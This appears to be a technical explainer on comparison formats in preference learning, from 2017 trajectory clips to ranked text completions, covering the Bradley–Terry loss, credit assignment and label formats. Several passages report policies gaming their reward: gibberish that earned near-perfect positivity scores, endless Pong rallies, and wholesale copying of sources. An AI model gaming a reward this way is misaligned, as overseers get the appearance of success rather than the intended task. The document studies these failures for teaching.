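# Comparison formats in preference learning: from short trajectory clips to ranked text completions

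## How a human choice becomes a reward score

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system from human judgments of which behaviour is better. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The part that acts is called the policy, and it may be a program that moves a simulated robot or a language model that writes answers. In an arcade game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for either task as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a policy trained on a rough formula may score well without doing the job.

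A person could instead demonstrate the task for the system to imitate. That fails when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares a person's remaining role to that of a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but can still give useful feedback.

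In preference learning, a person compares a few samples of behaviour and picks the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any behaviour, and the policy then trains on those scores. Between 2017 and 2022, the samples changed from videos of a second or two to whole written answers, and the task changed from choosing between two samples to ranking nine. The statistical rule that turns these judgements into scores dates from 1952 and changed much less.

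### Why people compare instead of scoring

The obvious alternative to a comparison is a numerical rating. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first used ratings from 1 to 10, then abandoned them. Two good labelers (the people hired to judge) often used the scale differently, with some noise, so one person's 6 was another's 8 and the ratings had to be normalised before they could be pooled. Many ratings clustered at a few values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Labelers also adjusted to the new samples as the policy changed during training, so the same rating no longer represented the same quality.

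A comparison avoids much of this because the labeler sees both items at once and their private scale doesn't affect the result. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robots. They report this from experience and give no figure for it.

A choice between two items carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 10 could carry a little over three. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that, in the best case, ratings provide more information per label. Zhang and colleagues add that watching two behaviours to answer one question may take more time and attention than reacting to one.

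Christiano and colleagues ran the one controlled comparison of how learning from choices differs from learning from scores. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its choices and another to its exact scores. On the robot tasks, the choices worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict by regression. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Because the program made no human errors, the experiment tested how easily a network fits each kind of data, but not how reliably people provide it.

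### The training loop

A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could sit and judge. The reward model is there to stretch a small number of answers over all of it. In the system of Christiano and colleagues three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicted.
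2. Software cut pairs of clips out of the recorded behaviour and sent them to a person. A clip, or trajectory segment, is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, shown as video.
3. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far, and its new scores went back to the first process.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same loop to text. For each input, a language model wrote four responses and a labeler chose the best. Their reward model was a copy of that language model with a new final layer that output a single number. They then trained the policy against this number with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. On their simplest tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a reward model that then scored two million samples.

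The reward in the text version has a second part. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for text $y$ written in response to input $x$, the policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the language model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy pays for every text that it now writes more readily than it used to. Ziegler and colleagues show what happens otherwise. In a test where a classifier of product reviews stood in for human judges of cheerfulness, a policy trained without the penalty earned almost perfect marks for positive feeling by writing gibberish.

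The loop runs more than once because the reward model is trained only on behaviour that people have judged. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour that no labeler has seen, and the scores for that behaviour are guesses. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on text, fresh judgments throughout training helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained without them. The extra judgments made no difference on simple changes of style.

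Later work ran the loop in separate rounds. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained on everything collected so far and repeated the process. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) added a step before the comparisons, in which labelers wrote example answers and the language model learned to imitate them. Researchers could repeat the later steps, but in practice most of the comparisons covered texts from these imitation-trained models, and only some covered texts from policies already trained with a reward model.

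### What the labelers saw

A query is one screen put to a labeler, whatever number of items it shows. A comparison is one ordered pair of items, which a labeler may give directly or which researchers may derive from a longer ranking. A completion is a whole text that a language model has written in answer to a prompt. The queries in the four studies looked like this:

| Study | Items in one query | What the labeler had to do |
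|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of one to two seconds, from a simulated robot or an Atari game | Pick the clip in which better things happen, or answer "tie" or "can't tell" |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Four continuations of a book excerpt, or four summaries of one text | Pick the best of the four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries of one post | Mark on a nine-point scale how confident they are that one is better |
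| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Four to nine completions of one prompt | Rank them all |

Early queries defined "better" more narrowly than later ones. The 2017 contractors received written rules for each task. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they had to compare movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes before judging, and then consider only what they saw in the clip. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another. By 2022, labelers were ranking answers to almost anything a customer might type, and had to infer what the customer wanted.

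### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model has to produce a number, and the labeler supplies only a choice. The usual bridge between the two is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in the journal *Biometrika* in 1952, in a paper on the method of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden score and makes the chance of each choice depend on the scores. For items $A$ and $B$ with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

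$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to each step, while a completion gets a single score for the whole text.

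Rearranging the formula shows that the difference $r_A - r_B$ equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers $A$. A difference of 1 means odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

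$$L = -\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A).$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are 1 and 0 if the labeler chose $A$, and 0 and 1 if the labeler chose $B$. After a clear choice, only one term is nonzero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's reward and $r_l$ is the loser's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

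The gradient of this loss, meaning the direction and strength with which each answer moves the scores, takes one line to derive. The slope of $\sigma$ at $t$ is $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, so the slope of $-\log\sigma(t)$ is $-(1-\sigma(t))$. Write $p$ for the probability that the model had given to the answer the labeler actually chose. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = +(1-p).$$

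Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, both in proportion to $1-p$. The scores therefore barely change when the model already gave the human's choice a high probability, and change much more when it gave that choice a low one. Zhao derives the same factor for direct preference optimization, a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

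| Score difference | Chance that the labeler picks the higher-scored item | Push on the scores if so | Push if the labeler picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1.386 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose that summary $A$ has a score of 2 and summary $B$ a score of 1, and that each step moves the scores by a tenth of the push. If the labeler picks $A$, the scores become 2.027 and 0.973. If the labeler picks $B$, they become 1.927 and 1.073, a change nearly three times as large. (In a real network the push acts on shared parameters, so the scores of similar texts move too.)

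Over many answers the pushes balance. If labelers prefer $A$ in 80% of the queries that show this pair, the upward pushes on $A$ total $0.8(1-P)$ and the downward pushes total $0.2P$, where $P$ is the model's probability for $A$. The two are equal when $P$ is 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.386. The model therefore learns from disagreement between labelers, because the rate of disagreement sets the difference between the scores. If everyone always preferred $A$, no finite difference would minimize the loss, and the difference would keep growing until something else stopped it. Christiano and colleagues limited it with a penalty on large network weights, which they adjusted based on the error on held-out comparisons.

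### The missing zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives $A$ a score of 7 and $B$ a score of 6. The difference is still 1 and the chance is still 73%, because the factor $e^5$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The two sets of scores therefore can't be distinguished by collecting more comparisons. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, so a score of 7, or any positive score, does not by itself mean that the text is good.

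Zhao proves that a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt, rather than one constant for all prompts, without changing any predicted preference, as long as each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore give 6 to a poor answer about cooking and 2 to an excellent one about tax law and still fit every label.

Researchers fix the zero point separately, by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread. Ziegler and colleagues did the same, calculating the average and spread from texts generated by the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did so with the answers their labelers wrote. Each convention removes one overall constant but doesn't change the offsets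 that can differ from prompt to prompt.

In principle, the offsets do not harm the trained policy. Zhao shows that the ideal policy under the penalised reward above gives each text a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. An offset that depends only on the prompt multiplies this expression by the same factor for every candidate text, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. But the offsets make raw scores misleading as grades for comparing texts across prompts.

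Multiplying the scores changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling them turns a difference of 1 into 2 and raises the predicted probability that a labeler picks the higher-scoring option from 73% to 88%, which can be tested against labelers' actual choices. Comparisons therefore fix the unit of the scale, but only if the labelers' errors follow the logistic curve.

### Assumptions that real answers strain

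The model puts every item on one scale that all labelers share, which has a testable consequence. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ with odds of 4 to 1, and $B$ to $C$ with the same odds, they must prefer $A$ to $C$ with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The preferences of people who judge by several criteria may not fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two driving styles, one more comfortable and the other faster, whose ranking depends on which criterion the judge has in mind. Pooling the answers then loses information. If half the labelers firmly prefer the comfortable ride and half the fast one, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if no labeler had a preference. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the factors that affect real labels but are missing from the formula.

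The loss also sums comparisons as if they were independent. This assumption is doubtful when one contractor answers thousands of queries in a row, and false when the comparisons come from a single ranking. One person's ranking of nine completions, made in one reading, yields 36 pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, treats a whole ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item.

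The formula leaves no probability for a tie, since the chances of the two possible answers add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues still let people declare a tie and recorded it as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. They discarded comparisons that people answered with "can't tell". Other models give ties their own probability.

Finally, the formula implies that errors almost disappear as the difference in scores grows. At a difference of 5 it gives the lower-scored item a 0.7% chance of being chosen, and at 10 a chance of about one in 22,000. But a labeler presses the wrong arrow key about as often on an easy pair as on a hard one. Because unexpected answers change the scores most during training, a slip on an obvious pair does the most damage. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces the formula's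 probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$ and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

This small change means that extremely surprising answers go from having the most influence on the scores to having almost none. When a person chooses the option scored 10 points lower, the plain model pushes the scores with almost the full force of 1. With the allowance, the push falls below 0.001, because a slip is now a far more likely explanation. When the chosen option is only 1 point lower, the force is still 0.61, compared with 0.73 before. Christiano and colleagues adopted the allowance after early experiments, but they did not test removing it when they removed other components one at a time, so its separate contribution is unknown. The loss functions that Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues published for their text models contain no such term.

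## Choosing what is judged: a short clip or a whole completion

The Bradley–Terry formula works for any two scored items, whatever their size, so anyone who collects judgments has to decide how much behaviour each item contains. With a small item, the reward model learns fairly exactly which behaviour led to the judgment, but a person may struggle to make sense of what they see. A large item is easier to understand, but one judgment then covers many actions, good and bad. Preference learning moved from video clips to whole written answers, but several groups have gone back to smaller units since 2023.

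### The clips of 2017

Christiano and colleagues showed people 1.5-second clips of simulated robots. The length of a time step, one cycle of observing and acting, varies between simulations, so these clips contained 15 to 60 steps. Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds and contained 25 steps.

The researchers did not assume that they could reset the simulation to a chosen state, so the two clips in a query usually started from different situations. In a shooting game, one player might have three lives left and the other only one. Contractors had to ignore such differences, even if one player had already reached a later level. A clip that started after the player's death counted as average play, while a clip that showed the death was definitely bad.

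These instructions suit a score that is the sum of the rewards for a clip's steps:

$$r(\text{clip}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \hat r(o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $\hat r$ is the network's reward for that step and $k$ is the number of steps. Small differences accumulate. If the steps of one Atari clip score 0.04 more on average than those of another, the difference over 25 steps is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the better clip is 73%. A 60-step robot clip needs an average difference of only 0.017 per step to reach the same prediction, and a 15-step clip needs 0.067.

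A clip's score is the sum of its steps' predicted rewards, so each answer affects the reward for every step in the clip equally. Suppose a player idles for 20 steps and then hits an enemy ship. If that clip wins, training raises the predicted reward for each idle step as much as for the hit. Only further queries correct this mistake, because they include losing clips that contain idling but few that contain hits.

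Adding up rewards also ignores order, so the same steps in a different sequence would get the same score. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes people don't care when in the clip something happens. Any rule about how good and bad moments combine also has to fit into the rewards for single steps. In the Reacher task, a robot arm had to stay close to a target, and contractors were told that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A penalty equal to the distance would score these the same, since distances of 0 and 2 have the same average as 1 and 1. A penalty equal to the squared distance matches the instruction, because it averages 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

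### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues tested whether clips were better than still images by shortening the clips to a single step. They ran the test only on the robot tasks, because the Atari reward model takes several consecutive frames as input. They used 700 labels from a program that knew the true reward and averaged five runs. Performance differed greatly, and they concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results.

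The program can read the reward of a single frame perfectly, so human confusion can't explain the gap. Each answer about a clip gave the network more to learn from. But the experiment tested only single steps and clips of 15 to 60 steps, so it doesn't show which length is best.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on their experience with human judges. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, whatever the length. Beyond a certain point, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clip for which it did. Lengthening a clip up to that point adds almost no judging time, while lengthening it further adds more time and makes each frame less useful for training the network. They published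 no measurements of judging time against clip length, so other researchers who adopt the rule can't check how sharp the turning point was.

There were two further reasons to avoid very short clips in the Atari games. People often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. Points are also rare in some games, so many pairs of clips contain no reward and end in a tie. Ties never made up a large majority of the data, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to their use of clips instead of single states.

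Even 1.7 seconds may have been too short for Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The policy trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and hard to evaluate. A policy trained on the program's answers about clips of the same length eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the clips contained enough information, but people apparently failed to extract it. This evidence is weak because there was only one run with human answers, and disagreement between contractors or their uneven pace of work may also have hurt performance. The researchers report no run with longer Qbert clips.

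### One score for a whole text

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model's single score for a finished text has to train a policy that wrote the text token by token. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write the usual arrangement as

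$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of text $y$ for prompt $x$ and $T$ is the position of the last token. Before the end, the policy gets only the penalty for departing from the original language model, which *SCAR* (2025) writes as a separate term for every token.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, call this a bandit formulation, after the slot machine, because the whole text counts as a single action with a single reward. The training algorithm, PPO, still adjusts the probability of each token. To do so, it uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the eventual reward from an unfinished text. Apart from the penalty, that network learns only from the final scores.

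When labelers compare whole completions, both texts answer the same request, so labelers don't have to ignore a lucky or unlucky start. They also see each sentence in context. The reward model can take order into account, which matters much more in an argument or a recipe than in 25 steps of a robot's run.

A label on a whole completion doesn't show which parts were good. If a ten-sentence answer loses because one sentence is false, its low score also counts against the nine true ones. The problem grows with length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how language models learn from delayed rewards, describes an AI agent that makes one wrong call to an outside tool on its third turn. The dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake.

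### The regret objection

Adding up each clip's rewards assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If two clips each last two steps, both score −2, even if the agent walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. If only the total mattered, people would choose between them at random, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the clip in which the agent walks towards the goal.

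Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the greatest total reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$. If actions have predictable effects, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The first term is the highest expected return from the clip's starting state. The bracket adds the reward collected during the clip to the highest expected return from its final state. Regret is zero when every decision in the clip is optimal, and the probability of preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$.

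Suppose both clips start six steps from the goal, so $V^*(s_0)$ is −6. The first clip moves two steps towards the goal, which earns −2 and leaves four steps to go, for a total of −6 and a regret of 0. The second moves two steps away, which also earns −2 but leaves eight steps to go, for a total of −10 and a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the model that uses the sum of rewards.

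To test this on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum model and 0.69 for random guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person chose. The regret model predicts better, but the difference is small and neither model predicts individual answers well. Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people's choices still correlated with how much the van's prospects had improved, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

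The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, reward models based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on the sum. With about 180 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of pairs that Knox and colleagues collected solely to help the models based on the sum. Without that batch, the driving policies based on the sum performed worse than random movement.

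Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best behaviour in a task that ends at a goal. At −1 per step, the best policy reaches the goal quickly, but at +1 per step, it avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. The summed model predicts the same choices between equally long clips for both rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the clips' scores and the constant cancels. The regret model predicts different choices for the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes because the moment an episode ends can reveal the goal, and this also avoided the problem with the constant.

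Regret is hard to calculate, however, because the learner must find the best possible behavior under a reward function it is still learning, and find it again whenever that function changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in a small grid where the reward was a weighted sum of known features. A later paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), acknowledges that the summed model remains appealing because it is simpler and much existing research builds on it. It also points to contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from the preferences.

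The regret model also requires more of the judge, who has to recognise good play. The delivery workers had practised on the map and knew every reward, while a contractor who has played an Atari game for five minutes may know little about good strategy. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the interface. Christiano and colleagues pushed contractors towards outcomes by telling them to consider only what they saw.

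The push did not fully work. In the racing game Enduro, contractors still judged prospects, tending to reward any progress towards passing a car. This helped the policy trained on their answers outperform one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. The policy trained on the score rarely passed cars while exploring at random.

The Enduro result suggests that treating regret as if it were summed reward can be harmless or even useful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. If people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by summed reward, the value that best fits each step is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In principle, a policy that maximises the total of these values will always choose a best action. The danger is again an added constant,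 because if the learned values are all slightly too high, a policy may put off ending a task to collect more of them.

Whole completions avoid most of this dispute. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models make identical predictions when two items start in the same situation, both reach a final state and actions have predictable effects. The starting prospects are then equal and the remaining prospects are zero, so only the sums of reward can differ. Two completions of one prompt meet these conditions, since adding a token to a text always has the same effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also cites a 2024 result that the standard training method for language models follows from either assumption.

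A conversation is different because it continues after the reply being judged. A labeler may prefer a clarifying question to a mediocre answer because of the exchange they expect to follow, and the score for that reply then includes a guess about later turns.

### Rewards for parts, from judgments of the whole

A reward model can score a different unit from the one people judge. The 2017 network scored single steps although people judged only clips, and researchers have since done the same with text.

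An experiment by Wu and colleagues tests whether earlier rewards help even when the judge stays the same. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write less toxic text. The judge was Perspective, a classifier that other people's labels had already taught to score toxicity from 0 to 1, so no one answered any queries. One policy received $1 - P(\text{whole text})$ at the end, where $P$ is the toxicity score. The other was rewarded after every sentence by the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. These changes add up to

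$$\sum_{j} \big[P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = P(\text{no text}) - P(\text{whole text}),$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. For a given prompt, the two totals differ only by a constant, so the main difference is when the reward arrives. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one final reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The second policy also learned in fewer training steps and wrote more fluent text. The cost was more calls to the classifier, and with a limit of 48 tokens the texts were far shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

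Yin and colleagues divided texts more finely and learned the rewards from human preferences between whole answers. Their software starts a new segment wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average of these scores predicts which answer people preferred.

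Averaging scores instead of summing them matters more for text than for video, because texts vary in length and a sum of mostly positive scores would favour the longer one. Clips of equal length rank the same way under both methods. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, and they warn that other datasets may need a different rule. When training the policy, they return to summing the rewards, after adjusting each one for its position in the text.

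They then compared several units on three small models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the win rate (%) on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Unit that earns a reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.9 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 14.5 | 16.3 / 10.4 |
| Whole text | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
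| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | no result given | no result given |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best throughout. Yin and colleagues also conclude that sentence and token rewards generally do no better than whole-text rewards, but this conclusion is based on the first model. With the other two models, token rewards did better than whole-text rewards on both measures.

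The segment method's advantage depends heavily on the adjustment for position. Without it, the method scored 19.6 instead of 31.1 on the first model's AlpacaEval test, well below the whole-text method. When the researchers scored segments with an ordinary whole-text reward model, the result was 14.4, worse than before training, so a reward model trained on whole texts evidently scores segments poorly.

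Other methods keep the whole-text reward and divide it among the parts. *SCAR* uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution across the different teams it could join. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) measures how the reward model's score changes when each sentence is slightly altered, then uses a model of bargaining to divide a fixed total. Both methods base the shares on the reward model's behavior. The labelers gave only an overall preference, so their answers don't show whether they liked the sentences that received the largest shares.

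### Asking people to mark the parts

Researchers can ask people which parts of a text they liked, but the field has been moving away from this. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, reports that early reward models for single reasoning steps relied on human annotation, while recent ones emphasise automated labels. Two studies did ask people to mark parts of a text, and also collected whole-text comparisons from the same workers.

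In the study by Wu and colleagues, a language model answered factual questions from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unverifiable claims in its answers, and noted missing information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given stretch of text contained one. The researchers therefore scored relevance for each part of a sentence, accuracy for each sentence and completeness for the whole answer, using a separate reward model for each.

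For the comparison format, the workers judged all six pairs among four answers. This took about six minutes per question, the same as marking up one answer. But the reward model trained on overall preferences predicted them with only 57.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model, which also compared pairs of whole answers but on one criterion, reached 70.9%. Asking a narrower question therefore seems to help even when whole answers are compared.

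The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every type than the one trained on overall preferences. When workers compared the general quality of the two, they preferred the error-trained policy in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. If those figures cover all 200 questions in the human evaluation, the difference is 61 wins against 49, which could easily be chance. The marks also showed both where an error was and what kind it was, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from judging a smaller unit.

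Marking parts also moves a decision from the labeler to the researcher. Someone who compares two whole answers decides for themselves whether a false claim is worse than a digression. Wu and colleagues had to set the weight of each reward by hand. Raising the weight on relevance produced shorter, less complete answers with more factual errors. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long passages from its sources, and the average answer length rose from about 102 to 179.

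CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used highlighted passages to create comparisons of whole texts. Annotators read two long answers, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons and then chose the better answer. On average, they highlighted 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The language model that wrote each answer then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version was treated as better than the one before it, so the two texts in a pair differed mainly in the passage the annotator had disliked.

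The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for just choosing the better one, because most of the work was careful reading. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but their agreement on the exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues don't see the disagreement over passages as noise, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well have accepted each other's marks.

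Human judges then compared the trained models, which were rated on the Elo scale. Training on the ordinary choices gave a rating of 1465, and training on the step-by-step edits gave 1634, so the second model should win about 73% of the time. But there were only 263 human comparisons across seven models, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The edited versions also drew on the language model's own rewriting, and the models trained on edits had an extra round of imitation training on the finished rewrites, though this round alone did not improve the rating. Training on direct comparisons between each original answer and its final rewrite gave a rating of 1612, and the further gain from using every intermediate step was not statistically significant.

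## Choosing how many items to show: a pair, the best of four, or a ranking

Timings by CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people judging whole completions spend most of their effort reading. Adding completions to a query adds reading, but the labeler reads the prompt only once and can compare each completion with all the others. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI asked labelers first to pick the best of four completions, then to compare pairs, and then to rank four to nine completions to train InstructGPT. Several large human-labeled datasets since then have used pairs again.

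### The best of four

Labelers for Ziegler and colleagues read a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and four continuations of up to 24 tokens each. To judge cheerfulness, they considered the characters, the narrator and the events. They had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. In the summary tasks, the text could be up to 500 tokens long and each summary up to 75. The written rules were short, so labelers also learned from examples that the researchers had judged themselves.

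Ziegler and colleagues say they used four options because a larger set lets a person spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt. For a full-length Reddit post, one query contains 800 tokens, and the answer shows that one summary beat three others. Three separate pairs with the same post would contain 1,950 tokens. Of the 1,150 tokens saved, 1,000 come from reading the post once instead of three times.

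The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options. If the labeler picks completion $b$, then

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}},$$

where $r_0$ to $r_3$ are the four scores. (The published equation omits the minus sign, without which training would push the winner's score down.) The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula again. Adding a constant to all four scores still changes nothing.

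The gradient also keeps its earlier form. Training raises the chosen completion's score in proportion to $1-p_b$, where $p_b$ is the probability the model gave that completion, and lowers each other completion's score in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so that the probabilities are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the labeler picks the first completion, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.39 and pushes the others down with forces of 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the labeler picks the last one instead, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.92, and most of the downward force applies to the first completion.

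A labeler who picks the best of four items does not rank the other three. The loss still lowers their scores by different amounts, but only because the model had already scored them differently.

### Back to two

Stiennon and colleagues worked on the same kind of Reddit summaries a year later, but showed only two at a time. Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. They then compared the summaries and marked their preference on a confidence scale. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style.

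Their account of the labeling process does not explain why they went from four summaries to two. They defend using comparisons instead of numerical ratings, which is a separate question. They also made two other changes to improve data quality: they sent out work in large batches, which made checking easier, and they stayed in close contact with labelers through detailed instructions, a chat room and regular feedback.

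Experience from 2019 suggests why a smaller query may have appealed to them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a public account of the work by Ziegler and colleagues, reports that labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible and could do so by selecting whichever summary copied from the source. It adds that comparing even two summaries often means weighing different faults. One summary may leave out the main point while the other gets a name wrong. Four flawed summaries involve up to six such trade-offs, and writing an interpretation of each would have taken twice as long as for two. But labelers can use the copying shortcut just as easily on a pair, so closer supervision probably did more to stop it than the smaller query.

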